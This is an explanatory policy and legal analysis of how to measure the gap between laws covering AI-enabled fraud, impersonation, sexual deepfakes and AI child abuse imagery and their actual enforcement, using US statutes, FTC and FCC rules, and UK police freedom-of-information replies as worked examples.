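# Measuring the gap between laws that cover AI harms and their enforcement

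## Background: laws on paper and laws in use

Much of the harm that people do with generative AI (software that produces text, images, audio or video on request), such as fraud, was a crime or a civil wrong before the software existed. Officials and companies often point this out when somebody proposes a new law on AI, and they are often right that existing laws cover the harm. But a law has little effect if nobody enforces it, and police, prosecutors and regulators may bring very few cases over a harm that the law plainly forbids. To measure the gap between law and enforcement, a researcher has to establish that a law covers the harm, count the cases that authorities have brought, and compare that count with an estimate of how often the harm happens.

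### Four kinds of harm

AI-enabled fraud is the use of AI to trick people out of money. The FBI's *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024), a public notice, gives examples such as invented social media profiles for romance scams, chatbots on fraudulent websites, and cloned voices used to beg relatives for emergency cash. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, company executives have authorised transfers of millions to fraudsters.

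Impersonation means posing as a real person or institution. Fraudsters often use it, but impostors also use cloned voices to get into bank accounts and fake recordings to ruin someone's reputation. In July 2026 the FBI warned that scammers were posing as staff of its Internet Crime Complaint Center, which takes reports of online fraud, to cheat people who had already lost money once. Their tools included AI-generated videos.

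A sexual deepfake is an intimate image of a real, identifiable person, made or altered with software without that person's consent. Deepfakes are by definition made with AI, though people faked photographs with ordinary editing tools long before, as *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026) points out. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2.2% said someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent.

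The fourth harm is AI-generated imagery of child sexual abuse, which may show a real child or an invented one. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to find and remove such material, assessed 13 AI-generated videos in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025, according to *The Deepfakes We Missed* (2026). The material does harm even when everyone who sees it knows it is fake.

These categories overlap, which makes counting difficult. A blackmailer who generates a nude picture of a victim and demands money has committed extortion and made a sexual deepfake. In a 2025 survey of young Australians cited in *Position* (2026), 41% of those who had suffered sexual extortion said that the blackmailer's material had been digitally manipulated. According to the same paper, one in 17 Americans aged 13 to 17 report that someone has targeted them with deepfake nudes. Police may record a fake nude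 of a 15-year-old as a child abuse image in one place and as harassment in another.

### Law in books and law in action

The American jurist Roscoe Pound gave the difference between written and practised law its usual name in a 1910 article, "Law in Books and Law in Action", which Decoux translated in *Le droit des livres et le droit en pratique* (2016). The article opens with Tom Sawyer and Huck Finn tunnelling towards their captive friend Jim. Tom has read that prisoners always dig with knives, so the boys try knives but make little progress. Tom then keeps asking for a knife until Huck hands him a pickaxe. Pound thought that lawyers constantly did something similar. When a rule stopped working, they kept it on paper and quietly changed what they did in practice.

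His bluntest example was police questioning. According to the textbooks of the day, the law protected a suspect in custody from interrogation before trial. Detectives interrogated suspects anyway, and whether the rule protected a suspect depended on money. Nobody used rough methods on a rich man suspected of breaking antitrust law, while officers bullied, starved or even tortured ordinary suspects until they confessed.

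The officials in that example acted, but on a different rule from the one in the books. The usual complaint about AI harms is that nobody acts on the rule at all. Pound did not separate the two situations, but he blamed inaction partly on lawyers' outdated habits of thought and on legislation too rigid and detailed for courts to fit to the case in front of them. He wrote far less about bad administration, though he considered it perhaps the most direct cause. His evidence was labour law, which had little effect even though keen supporters wanted officials to enforce it. Courts were slow and expensive, departments fought one another, and a local prosecutor or jury could set a state's law aside. He also granted that legislators pass some laws to please voters and never expect anyone to enforce them.

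The claim that an AI harm is "already illegal" describes the law as written, and it can be true even when a victim has almost no chance of seeing anyone investigate. *Are Existing Consumer Protections Enough for AI?* (Brennen, Frazier and Vinals Musquera, 2025) examines American law on housing, jobs, insurance and lending to test the argument that existing law is enough. It finds that the broad wording of state consumer statutes plausibly covers AI-driven misconduct, but that these statutes typically operate after the fact, so there may be no enforcement until someone has suffered a harm that the statute recognises.

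In *Between Niti and Nyaya*, Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) borrow a similar pair of terms from the economist Amartya Sen, who used *niti* for formal rules and institutions and *nyaya* for what they deliver to people. They cite a review of public records that could verify implementation of fewer than 40% of 45 federal AI requirements in the United States. The share implemented is probably higher, since agencies may comply without publishing the fact, but the finding suggests that the gap Pound described extends to the duties governments give themselves.

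Four definitions keep the books and the practice apart:

- **Nominal coverage** exists when a law's text, or an official reading of it, reaches a given harm, whether or not anyone has enforced it. The Take It Down Act, a 2025 US federal statute on intimate images, gave nominal coverage of sexual deepfakes before any prosecutor had used it. The scope needs care, because the FBI itself states that creating or distributing synthetic content is "not inherently illegal". Often the law reaches what someone does with a fake, and leaves the making of it alone.
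- An **enforcement action** is a formal step that a public authority takes against a person or firm, such as an arrest, charge, lawsuit, order, seizure, fine or conviction. Press conferences and public warnings do not qualify.
- The **enforcement gap** is the shortfall between the harms that a law covers and the enforcement actions that authorities take over them.
- **Unreported harm** consists of the incidents that never reach the police, a regulator or a hotline.

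### From harm to sentence

A criminal case depends on decisions by several different people, any of whom can end it. The table shows what happens to 1,000 incidents at each decision. The numbers are invented to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

| Step | Who acts | Cases left |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | The offender | 1,000 |
| Report | Victim, witness, platform or hotline | 200 |
| Police record | Police | 160 |
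| Suspect identified | Police, often with data from platforms and banks | 40 |
| Charge | Prosecutor, sometimes with a grand jury | 16 |
| Conviction | Defendant who pleads guilty, or judge or jury | 12 |
| Sentence | Usually the judge | 12 |

The first loss is typically large. In the United States, the justice system does not respond to most crime because so much of it is never discovered or reported, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *The Justice System*. Victims of AI harms have extra reasons not to report them. In *Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women* (2026), interviewees expected police officers to ask why they had put their photographs online, and many saw silence as the safer choice. Interviews like these explain why harm goes unreported but don't measure how much of it there is. Companies and individuals deceived by a cloned voice also hesitate to report it,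 out of embarrassment or fear of further harm.

A report becomes a police record only if an officer accepts that an offence may have taken place and files it under some heading. Investigators then have to find the offender. Fraud tends to leave a payment to trace, and the FBI asks victims for account numbers and the name of the institution that received the money. Sexual images may leave much less evidence. In South Korea, according to *My body is not your Porn* (2026), people made deepfakes through automated bots on the messaging service Telegram. The bots needed no sustained contact between people and left little that could identify their operators, and investigators could not get account and conversation data because Telegram did not cooperate.

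Once police have a suspect, prosecutors decide whether to bring a charge, and they may drop it later. In some American cases a grand jury, a panel of citizens who hear the prosecution's evidence, must also agree that it justifies a trial. Most American accounts put the arrest before the charge, so counts of arrests and charges for the same year will differ even when both are accurate. A court may also convict on a lesser offence than the one charged, and anyone who searches court records for the original offence will then miss the case. Sentences include probation, fines, compensation to the victim and prison.

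**Attrition** is the loss of cases between one stage and the next. Law students meet it as the "leaky pipe", the name it has in a criminal law course on Open Casebook, a site for free legal teaching materials. The survival rates multiply. In the table, victims or others report 20% of incidents, police record 80% of the reports and find a suspect in 25% of the records, prosecutors charge 40% of the suspects, and courts convict 75% of the people charged:

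0.20 × 0.80 × 0.25 × 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.012, or 12 convictions per 1,000 incidents.

If courts convicted every defendant, the number of convictions would rise only from 12 to 16. If reporting doubled and nothing else changed, it would rise to 24. In practice other things probably would change, since the extra reports might have weaker evidence or overload the same few detectives. Still, the calculation shows why a low number of convictions is poor evidence that courts are lenient.

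Not all attrition is a failure. Police sometimes arrest a person and later find that no crime took place, and prosecutors are right to drop such cases.

### From complaint to payment

The civil and regulatory route starts with a complaint. An inquiry may follow, then a lawsuit or an order, then a penalty, though the money isn't always collected. The defendant is often a company, and in common-law countries the standard of proof is usually lower than in a criminal trial. A regulator can also open an inquiry without waiting for a victim to come forward, so it can address some harm that victims don't report.

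In the United States, federal agencies can sue or issue orders. So can state attorneys general, the chief legal officers of the 50 states, who rely heavily on state statutes against unfair or deceptive business practices. Private plaintiffs can sue where a statute or the common law gives them a claim. Brennen and colleagues describe litigation over software that recommends rents to landlords, in which the Justice Department, state attorneys general and private litigants each brought cases. The plaintiffs also faced a problem of coverage, because antitrust law often requires proof of an agreement, which is hard to show when landlords never talk to each other and only follow the same program.

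A count of cases should list private lawsuits separately from enforcement actions, which only public authorities bring. In some areas private suits may be most of the activity, and a count of government cases alone would make the law look rarely used.

Whether a private person can sue depends on how the legislature or agency drafted the rule. Gaikwad and colleagues distinguish a duty on an agency from a right that an affected person can invoke. North Carolina's framework for the state's own use of AI directs agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but it creates no enforceable right, so a person whom an agency fails to notify cannot sue to enforce it. By contrast, Denmark's government proposed copyright amendments in 2025 that would give individuals exclusive control over imitations of their face and voice.

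Any dataset should record the last two steps in separate columns. Authorities announce a penalty on the day they win it, but they may collect it years later, only in part, or not at all, particularly when the defendant is insolvent or operates from another country.

### What a count can settle

A measurement can show how often a covered harm leads to an enforcement action, and at which step most cases drop out. It can also compare the result with a baseline, which is important for finding the cause. Suppose police charge someone in 2% of the AI-enabled frauds they record. If they charge someone in 2% of all frauds, the use of AI is incidental and the problem lies with fraud policing in general. If they charge someone in 10% of other frauds, something about the AI cases is getting in the way.

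A count of enforcement actions alone cannot show whether a law is good or whether officials should enforce it more. American officials may lawfully decide whether to act and how, as the Bureau of Justice Statistics explains, so a low count may reflect a choice that many people would defend. Sociologists of law faced a related problem with the many "gap studies" they produced from the late 1960s onwards. By the 1980s, critics were objecting that these researchers assumed that a law has a purpose and that a scholar can identify it.

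Sudan's cybercrime law illustrates that objection. It punishes online disinformation with up to four years in prison, flogging, or both. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) treats it as a law that could apply to deepfakes but lacks clear enforcement mechanisms and the political will behind them. Any measure that compares a law's nominal coverage with the number of cases would show an enforcement gap here. But the same article of the law covers false information spread to "diminish the prestige of the state", so a rising case count could as easily mean that police were pursuing the government's critics.

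## Testing a claim that existing law covers a harm

Checking that a law covers a harm comes before counting any cases under it, and in the United States the answer has political consequences.

### The argument over existing law

American regulators have made the best-known claims that existing law already applies to AI. In September 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, announced a batch of cases called Operation AI Comply. The FTC's chair, Lina Khan, said that "there is no AI exemption from the laws on the books", according to *AI and the Law*, an enforcement survey from the law firm McDermott Will & Emery. In 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had told lenders that their duty to give specific reasons when they refuse credit had "no special exemption for artificial intelligence", in guidance that Brennen and colleagues cite.

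Those statements mean only that a fraudster or a lender cannot escape a law by using software, not that every harm is covered by some law. At the time, Khan's own agency was proposing to widen a rule because it left out a common kind of impersonation.

Since 2025, politicians and advocates have used the claim to argue that states should regulate AI less. State lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). The Trump administration's main complaint is that a patchwork of state rules holds American companies back. That complaint leaves open what would protect people if the state rules went away. According to Brennen and colleagues, the usual answer is that consumer law already covers many AI risks, or at least the most worrying ones.

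The FTC now describes its job in similar terms. Its *Statement of Regulatory Priorities* (2026) says that Congress set it up as "a cop on the beat for our markets, not to make the rules". Its head of consumer protection, Christopher Mufarrige, told a conference in January 2026 that there was "no appetite for anything AI-related" among its planned rules, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC to Avoid AI Regs Focus on Kids Privacy Sparing Rulemaking* (2026). Chisholm's *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have*, an October 2026 essay for the free-market Foundation for Economic Education, urges legislators to start with existing laws. Londono (2026) takes a softer line in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute. He expects the threat of a presidential veto to push the new Congress towards light rules that still deal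 with the core concerns.

A House draft from June 2026, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would override certain state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The override would cover laws "targeting the development of AI models", as Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* quotes it, so ordinary fraud statutes would presumably survive. The draft also puts new duties on large developers, so its sponsors evidently don't think existing law is enough for the most dangerous systems. A Senate draft would also override state AI laws, but it would give AI firms a duty of care and let Washington block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

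In December 2025, a White House executive order told the FTC to explain how an existing law, section 5 of the FTC Act, overrides state laws that require changes to truthful AI outputs. Section 5 bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The agency proposed a policy statement in 2026, which Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026) summarises. Jung (2026), in *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority is Limited*, doubts that the agency has much power to override state laws.

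Critics of the view that existing law is enough point to gaps in what the law covers. Brennen and colleagues found no federal or state law that requires insurers to test the accuracy of AI models that set prices or decide claims. Most states also let insurers use data that serve as proxies for protected characteristics such as religion. Romero-Moreno's 2026 article *The enforced technical mandate* calls the British and European legal response to deepfake fraud fragmented.

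Other critics accept that a law applies but doubt that victims can use it. Employers may not discriminate by race or sex, whatever software they use. However, rejected applicants will probably never learn why they were rejected, and they have no statutory right to a specific explanation, according to Brookings' *Addressing overlooked AI harms beyond the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025). The McDermott Will & Emery survey, from about the start of 2025, described enforcement against AI harms up to then as "limited". A draft that a House Democrat floated in October 2026 would make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue the developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The draft suggests that its sponsor thinks suing is too hard under current law.

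The claim that existing law covers AI harms can only be tested one harm at a time. A cloned voice on a phone call and a biased insurance price fall under different statutes, and the law may cover one well and the other hardly at all.

### The steps of the test

The test takes one harm, one wrongdoer and one legal provision at a time.

1. Name the conduct and the wrongdoer. "AI impersonation" is too vague, since one person may sell the cloning software, another may clone a voice with it and a third may make the call. Curl and Rozenshtein divide the AI industry into seven stages, from chip designers to end users, and a law that covers people at one stage may miss everybody else.
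2. Name the provision, down to the section number. "Fraud law" has no elements that anyone could check.
3. Check each element, meaning each fact that a prosecutor or plaintiff must prove. If one is missing, the provision doesn't cover the conduct, however well the others fit.
4. Check when the provision came into force. One statute can have several dates. The criminal penalties in the Take It Down Act applied from 19 May 2025, but platforms had another year to set up a process for removing images within 48 hours of a victim's request. The number of actions against platforms under that duty in 2025 had to be zero.
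5. Check the territorial reach. Many online offenders live in a different country from their victims, and some statutes cover only conduct at home.
6. Check who may enforce the provision. It is safest to read the statute for this, because even specialists slip. Curl and Rozenshtein write that the Take It Down Act lets victims sue, but the Act relies on prosecutors and, for the platforms' duty, on the FTC.
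7. Check the remedy, such as prison, a fine, an order to stop or compensation. Two provisions may forbid the same act and offer the victim very different things.
8. Look for a constitutional bar or an immunity. Section 230, a federal statute from 1996, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The Take It Down Act didn't amend it, and Brookings lists the relationship between the two as an open question.

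The result is one of four grades. Coverage is **clear** when every element fits on an ordinary reading and nothing prevents enforcement.

The claim is **arguable** when the outcome depends on a reading of the law that courts have not confirmed. Many claims about AI are in this category. TechFreedom (2026), a technology policy think tank, pointed out to the FTC in March that none of the agency's consumer protection cases involving AI appeared to have produced a decision on the merits from a court, the commissioners or the agency's own judge. Several of the companies settled. A settlement shows how the agency reads the law and that one company preferred not to fight, but it doesn't bind the next defendant.

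Coverage is **barred** when a law's text covers the harm but a constitution, an immunity or a court order blocks enforcement. More than half of American states have laws on deceptive AI-generated campaign material. Federal courts have blocked California's and Hawaii's, reasoning that such broad laws could deter parody and satire, as Curl and Rozenshtein explain. A bar may apply to only some uses of a provision. That was the issue in a 2026 federal appeals court ruling on possession of AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

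The last grade is **not yet in force**. One example is the European Union's requirements for high-risk AI systems, which will apply from December 2027, according to Romero-Moreno.

A provision with a missing element should be entered as "not covered" instead of graded. Each grade should carry a date, because courts and agencies change their interpretations.

### A cloned voice on the telephone

Suppose a man copies a few seconds of a student's voice from an online video and feeds it to a commercial cloning service. He then phones the student's grandmother, who lives in another state, and tells her in her grandson's voice that he is under arrest and needs bail money. She sends it. People ran this fraud long before voice cloning. One woman who received such a call told the FTC that the callers "sound so true and reliable", according to a notice in the Federal Register (2024), the US government's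 official journal.

#### Wire fraud

The federal wire fraud statute, section 1343 of title 18 of the US Code, dates from 1952. A prosecutor must prove a scheme to get money or property through lies that matter to the victim's decision, an intent to defraud, and a transmission by wire, radio or television across a state or national border to carry out the scheme. The statute lists "sounds" among the things transmitted. The call to the grandmother meets every element, and would even if she had hung up without paying, because the scheme need not succeed.

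If the caller and the victim were in the same state, the border element might fail, although the call or the payment may have crossed a state line on the way. A call from abroad easily meets the element, but American police may then be unable to arrest the caller. Only federal prosecutors can bring the charge. A convicted caller faces up to 20 years in prison, and the court can order him to repay the money. Free speech is no defence, since fraud is an established exception to the First Amendment. Existing law's coverage of this harm is therefore graded as clear.

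#### Section 5 of the FTC Act

Section 5 bans deceptive acts "in or affecting commerce". Under the FTC's long-standing policy, an act is deceptive if it is likely to mislead people acting reasonably about something that matters to their decisions. The agency doesn't have to prove that the caller meant to deceive. Section 5 also applies to a caller abroad who causes foreseeable injury in the United States.

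Section 5 clearly covers fake family-emergency calls, though a defence lawyer might say that a family emergency is not commerce. In 2024 the FTC proposed a rule against impersonating individuals. It may write rules of this type only about acts that are unfair or deceptive under section 5, so it was already treating such calls as unlawful.

The remedy is much weaker than under the wire fraud statute. Victims cannot sue under section 5, and a 2021 Supreme Court decision made it far harder for the agency to recover money for them. According to the Federal Register notice, without a specific rule the agency must first litigate before its own administrative judge and obtain a final decision from the commissioners. It must then get through any appeal and file a new case in federal court, where it has to prove that the conduct was fraudulent or dishonest. If the defendant has broken a rule, the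 agency can go straight to federal court and also seek civil penalties.

#### The impersonation rule

The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* (2024), which took effect on 1 April 2024, prohibits posing as a government body, a business or one of their officials or agents. *16 C.F.R. § 461.3* (2024) makes it unlawful to "materially and falsely pose as" a business or its officer. Lexaris' *16 CFR Part 461*, a copy of the rule, defines a business as any entity that provides goods or services, including charities. A grandson is neither a business nor a government body, so the rule doesn't cover a call from someone posing as a grandson.

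The rule would cover the fraud if the script changed slightly. These frauds often have a second voice, supposedly a police officer or a lawyer, who explains how to pay. The rule defines "government" to include state and local bodies and "officer" to include employees and agents, so someone who pretends to be a police officer or to work for a law firm breaks it.

The FTC knew about the omission. When it announced the rule in February 2024, it proposed extending it to cover impersonation of individuals and warned that AI-generated deepfakes threatened to "turbocharge this scourge". Its draft defined an individual as a person, entity or party, "whether real or fictitious", which would have covered both the grandson and an invented online lover. State consumer agencies had told the FTC that they received thousands of complaints a year about impostors outside the rule's two categories.

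The proposal then stalled. The FTC held an informal hearing on 17 January 2025, three days before the change of president, according to the timeline in *FTC Impersonation Scams Rule Comments*. In June 2026 the official online code, eCFR's *Title 16*, still showed only the original three sections. The FTC's *Regulatory Agenda* (2026), published in August, lists the rule among current rulemakings but gives no plan to cover individuals. In September the FTC (2026) asked the public whether to update the rule, but the question was about online platforms' role in promoting impersonation scams, and the title still mentioned only government and businesses.

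#### The ruling on AI voices

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 generally forbids calls to homes and mobile phones that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice" unless the recipient has consented. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone services, ruled that AI-generated human voices count as artificial. The ruling applied at once because the FCC was interpreting an existing law. A single call can violate the Act, although people usually describe the ruling as a ban on AI robocalls.

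How well the Act fits depends on how the man uses the software. If he plays a recording in the cloned voice, the call is clearly prerecorded. If an AI system holds the conversation, no person is speaking, and "artificial" easily describes the voice. But if he talks to the grandmother himself while software turns his voice into her grandson's, he could argue that a real person was speaking and that the software only disguised his voice.

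An FCC interpretation might not defeat that argument, because the Supreme Court held in June 2025, in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson*, that federal trial courts hearing private suits need not follow the agency's reading of this Act. The Act clearly covers a recording or an AI speaker, but its coverage of a disguised live voice is arguable.

Unlike the other three laws, the Act gives the grandmother a right to sue. She could claim $500 for the call, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly. For comparison, the median loss in FTC complaints about people posing as family or friends ranged from $614 to $800 between late 2021 and early 2024. The FCC and state attorneys general can also enforce the Act, which covers callers abroad who phone people in the United States. To sue, she would still need to know who phoned her.

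### The company that made the voice

The cloning service is easier to find than the caller, since it has a website and takes payments, but it is much harder to hold liable. Wire fraud requires an intent to defraud, and a company that sells the same product to audiobook publishers and game studios rarely has that intent. Prosecutors could charge it with aiding the fraud only if it knowingly helped. Under the 1991 Act, liability falls mainly on whoever makes the call, and a company that only supplies a voice normally doesn't make the call.

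Section 5 of the FTC Act is more likely to apply. Under an old line of cases, anyone who gives another person "a means of consummating a fraud" also violates the Act. In 2024 the FTC used this theory against Rytr, which sold an AI writing assistant, accusing it of giving customers the means to produce fake reviews. Rytr settled, but in December 2025 the agency set aside the resulting consent order. Mufarrige said that condemning a technology because someone might misuse it was "inconsistent with the law and ordered liberty", according to JD Supra's *FTC Reverses Rytr Consent Order Amid Push for Federal AI Standards*. The theory remains in the case law, so coverage is arguable, but the only agency that can use it has backed away from its main AI example.

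The FTC's 2022 draft of the impersonation rule would have banned providing the "means and instrumentalities" of impersonation. Supporters argued that this would help against scammers abroad, whom American courts cannot reach but who buy services from American companies. Trade groups objected that suppliers could be liable even if they knew nothing about the fraud. William MacLeod, who testified at the hearing, said that "People unaware of a fraud should not face massive liability for it". The FTC left the ban out of the final rule. In 2024 it proposed to restore the ban for suppliers who knew, or had reason to know, that someone would use their products for unlawful impersonation, but that proposal stalled along with the one on individuals.

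General-purpose tools are difficult for regulators because they have many honest users, and a company can know that fraud occurs without knowing that a particular customer is committing it. Under the FTC's 2024 wording, if adopted, a voice-cloning company would risk liability if it ignored repeated warnings about a particular account, but probably not if it had never heard of the caller.

| Law | The caller | The maker of the cloning tool | Who can enforce it |
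|---|---|---|---|
| Wire fraud statute | Clear | Not covered, unless it knowingly helped | Federal prosecutors |
| Section 5 of the FTC Act | Clear | Arguable | FTC |
| FTC impersonation rule | Not covered as a grandson; clear as a police officer or law firm | Not covered | FTC |
| 1991 telephone Act, as the FCC reads it | Clear for a recording or AI speaker; arguable for a disguised live voice | Normally not covered | FCC, state attorneys general, the person called |

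The grades affect how to interpret a low number of cases. If coverage is clear and the harm is common, few or no cases means an enforcement gap, and the next step is to find the stage at which cases drop out. If coverage is arguable, officials may be holding back because they expect to lose, so a researcher should count those cases separately. The grades are current as of December 2026, and a single court decision could move the whole arguable group into another grade.

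If a law is graded "barred" and has no cases, the gap is in the law rather than in its enforcement, and only a legislature or a higher court could close it. The same is true of conduct that no provision covers. For a law not yet in force, the count of cases should begin on the day it takes effect.

In 2024, the FTC left callers who pose only as someone's grandson out of its impersonation rule, and it hasn't added them since. A lack of cases against them under the rule would therefore not be evidence of lax enforcement.

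## Counting the cases

If federal prosecutors convict the man who cloned the grandson's voice, the docket (the court's running list of charges and filings in a case) will show a count of wire fraud under section 1343. Prosecutors use the same section against people who lie by email or in their own voices, so a reader won't be able to tell from the charges that the case involved AI.

### Charge substitution

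**Charge substitution** means prosecuting AI-enabled conduct under a general offence whose name and text don't mention AI. Prosecutors often have good reasons for it. Wire fraud, for example, already carries a long sentence and doesn't require them to prove anything about software. But as a result, there can be far fewer cases under AI-specific laws than cases that involve AI. *The Justice Department Owns a Bar*, from the federal courts newsletter Court Watch, describes a case in which a grand jury indicted someone for making threats after the accused allegedly threatened to use AI to create child exploitation material. A search limited to charges under deepfake or child abuse image laws would miss that case.

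*Cybercrime* (2023), by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined how 12 American agencies track online crime. Several said they sort cases by violation, but cybercrime is defined by its technique and may be charged as fraud, theft or computer intrusion. The Justice Department's computer crime section files cases by the statute charged. Its officials may call a case "cybercrime" in a press statement, but the word has no precise legal meaning. Homeland Security Investigations has codes for certain kinds of online crime, but relies on agents and their managers to enter them. AI is also a technique, so its use can go unrecorded in the same way.

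### Dockets and press releases

Searching dockets by statute section works best when the section covers only the conduct in question. The Take It Down Act puts real intimate images and "digital forgeries" in separate paragraphs of the same section, so a search for either has to specify the paragraph.

The defendant in the first conviction under that Act faced charges in a municipal court before federal agents arrested him in June 2025, according to Law360's *Ohio Man First To Be Convicted Under Anti-Revenge Porn Law*. The federal affidavit mentions the municipal case but does not name the charges, and the federal court sealed some of the record because it identified victims. A search of federal dockets would miss the municipal case and the sealed material, while a search of both courts might count the same man twice.

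Some enforcement actions have no defendant, so a count of people charged leaves them out. For example, in *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries*, the Justice Department announced the first domain seizure under the Act, after a federal judge found probable cause that people were using the domains to violate it.

Press releases often describe how the crime worked, so a keyword search of them can find an AI fraud that the docket lists only as wire fraud. However, prosecutors decide which cases to publicise. They probably announce novel AI cases more often than routine ones, and indictments more often than later dismissals. Journalists who read dockets, such as those behind Court Watch's *The Rabbit Hole*, find details that official announcements leave out, but they also choose cases for being interesting. Press releases and news reports are therefore useful for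 finding cases, but not for estimating what share of all cases involve AI.

### Official statistics

Police in England and Wales record each offence under a numbered code, which makes national totals easy to find. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) publishes figures for sharing or threatening to share intimate images. When a member of the public asked for more detail in 2025, the ONS had no breakdown of these offences by police force. It referred the person to the Crown Prosecution Service, the main prosecuting body, for charges and convictions. Figures for recorded offences and prosecutions therefore come from different organisations, and researchers have to combine them. According to the ONS, the police figures also cover only notifiable offences that someone reported and the police recorded.

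The codes follow legal categories, and the law on sharing intimate images treats real and fake ones alike. In December 2025 a member of Parliament asked how many reports of sexual deepfakes the police had recorded in each of the previous three years. The Home Office, which oversees the police, replied on 9 January 2026 in *Intimate Image Abuse* (2026). It pointed to figures for threats to share intimate images, but said that information on whether deepfakes were involved was "not centrally held". The sharing offences had covered deepfakes for about two years by then.

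A separate offence of creating a fake intimate image of an adult took effect in February 2026, and it has its own code. Entries under that code will identify fakes without a keyword search, though some may be made with ordinary editing software. West Midlands Police's list of intimate-image offences up to 28 February 2026 has no entries for creating such an image or asking someone else to create one. Less than a month of data is almost no evidence of how the force will use the law.

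### Searching police notes

When the codes don't help, the remaining option is to search what officers wrote. Most outsiders can do this only by asking a public body for its records through a freedom-of-information request.

In August 2025, Dorset Police (2025) answered a request for monthly figures since January 2023 on sharing intimate images, creating fake ones of adults, and making, distributing or possessing indecent images of children. The requester also asked the force to use an **AI flag**, a marker in a crime record showing that AI was involved, if it had one.

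Dorset had no such flag. Its analyst filtered the crime database by five offence codes and searched the log entries and incident summaries for "AI", "artificial intelligence", "deep fake" and "deepfake". The analyst put a space on each side of "AI" so that the search would not match words such as "said".

The search found 45 offences between September 2023 and June 2025. Thirty-five involved taking, making or distributing indecent images of children. Seven involved sharing or threatening to share intimate images, and three involved sending pictures of genitals, an offence the requester had not asked about.

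The count of 45 could be too low or too high. If the software matched the spaces in the search term literally, it would have missed "AI-generated" and any sentence that ended in "AI". The search would also have missed a fake that an officer called "photoshopped", and the filter excluded cases that police had filed as harassment or blackmail. But the count would include a case because an officer noted that the suspect denied using AI. The first match dates from September 2023, which may be when offenders in Dorset started using AI or when officers started writing the word in their notes.

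The high share of child abuse images partly reflects the law. Making a fake indecent image of a child was a crime throughout the period, while making a fake nude of an adult was not. Dorset's figures therefore cannot show which was more common.

Greater Manchester's search was less useful. On 5 January 2026 somebody asked the force how many cases it had dealt with since June 2025 under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which makes it an offence to create, or ask someone to create, a fake intimate image of an adult. Greater Manchester Police (2026) replied on 8 January that it had found two crimes. The correct number was zero, because the Act became law in June 2025 but these offences took effect only in February 2026.

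The force had searched a different offence, sharing or threatening to share intimate images. The two crimes it found were recorded under that offence and had at least one of the terms "deepfakes", "deep fakes", "AI", "fake" and "AI Generated" in the description of the offender's method. The force withheld any further detail, including whether it had charged anybody, because figures that small could identify a person. The reply is not evidence of how often people in Manchester make sexual deepfakes, or of whether police enforce the ban on making them, which had not yet taken effect.

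Even as a count of sharing offences, two may be too low. Had the software matched parts of words, "AI" would have brought up every note containing "said" or "email", and probably far more than two crimes. So it may have matched whole words only, in which case it would have missed an officer who wrote "deepfake" in the singular. (A search that distinguished capital letters would also explain the small number.)

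Greater Manchester has more than three times Dorset's population but a far lower count. Dorset searched five codes over a much longer period, while Greater Manchester searched one code over about seven months, so nothing about crime or policing in the two places can be inferred from the difference.

The Police Service of Northern Ireland (PSNI) has granted one of two similar requests and refused the other. In *Incidents Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), it refused to count crimes involving AI. Its records had no field for AI, and it estimated that checking 267,000 crimes by hand would take about 22,000 hours, or roughly five minutes each. The law lets a force refuse a request that would take more than 18 hours.

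About three months later, in PSNI's *Generative AI* (2026), the same force answered a question about reports of generative AI by searching its call-handling system for "AI". It found 48 calls in 2024 and 63 in 2025, and replied that reports had increased. It also listed the 2025 calls. Thirteen were mental health calls, and one caller believed that AI had hacked his accounts after he had talked to the chatbot Grok. Without the 13, the total for 2025 is 50. The force did not list the 2024 calls, so readers can't tell how many of those 48 were also irrelevant, and the increase may not be real.

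Comparing police forces is even harder. England and Wales have 43 territorial forces, and their different systems, training and policies lead to inconsistent records with missing fields, according to CREST's *From Narratives to Insight*, which examines using machine learning to extract data from police notes. Such software could greatly reduce the 22,000 hours, but it can't recover details that officers didn't record.

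### AI as the tool and AI as the lie

A keyword search also mixes cases where somebody uses AI to cause harm, as the caller did with the cloned voice, with cases where a firm lies about AI to sell something. The FTC's Operation AI Comply included both. The case against Rytr concerned a tool that could produce fake reviews, while the case against DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", concerned whether the product worked as well as the company claimed.

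Regulators can prosecute a false claim about AI in the same way as a false claim about a diet pill, so such cases are not evidence that anybody is enforcing the law against voice cloning or sexual deepfakes. Including them in the total will make the enforcement gap look smaller than it is. Each entry in a dataset should therefore record whether AI was the tool, the subject of the lie, or incidental, as when a thief asks a chatbot for directions. A few cases will need two labels. For example, a fake investment firm might invent an AI trading system and promote it with a deepfake of a celebrity.

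### Reading the case files

The best available model for counting cases that involve a technology few statutes mention is *Cyber Technology in Federal Crime* (2024), by the U.S. Sentencing Commission, which sets guidelines for federal judges. The report counts people who used hacking, cryptocurrency or the dark web, a part of the internet that ordinary browsers can't reach.

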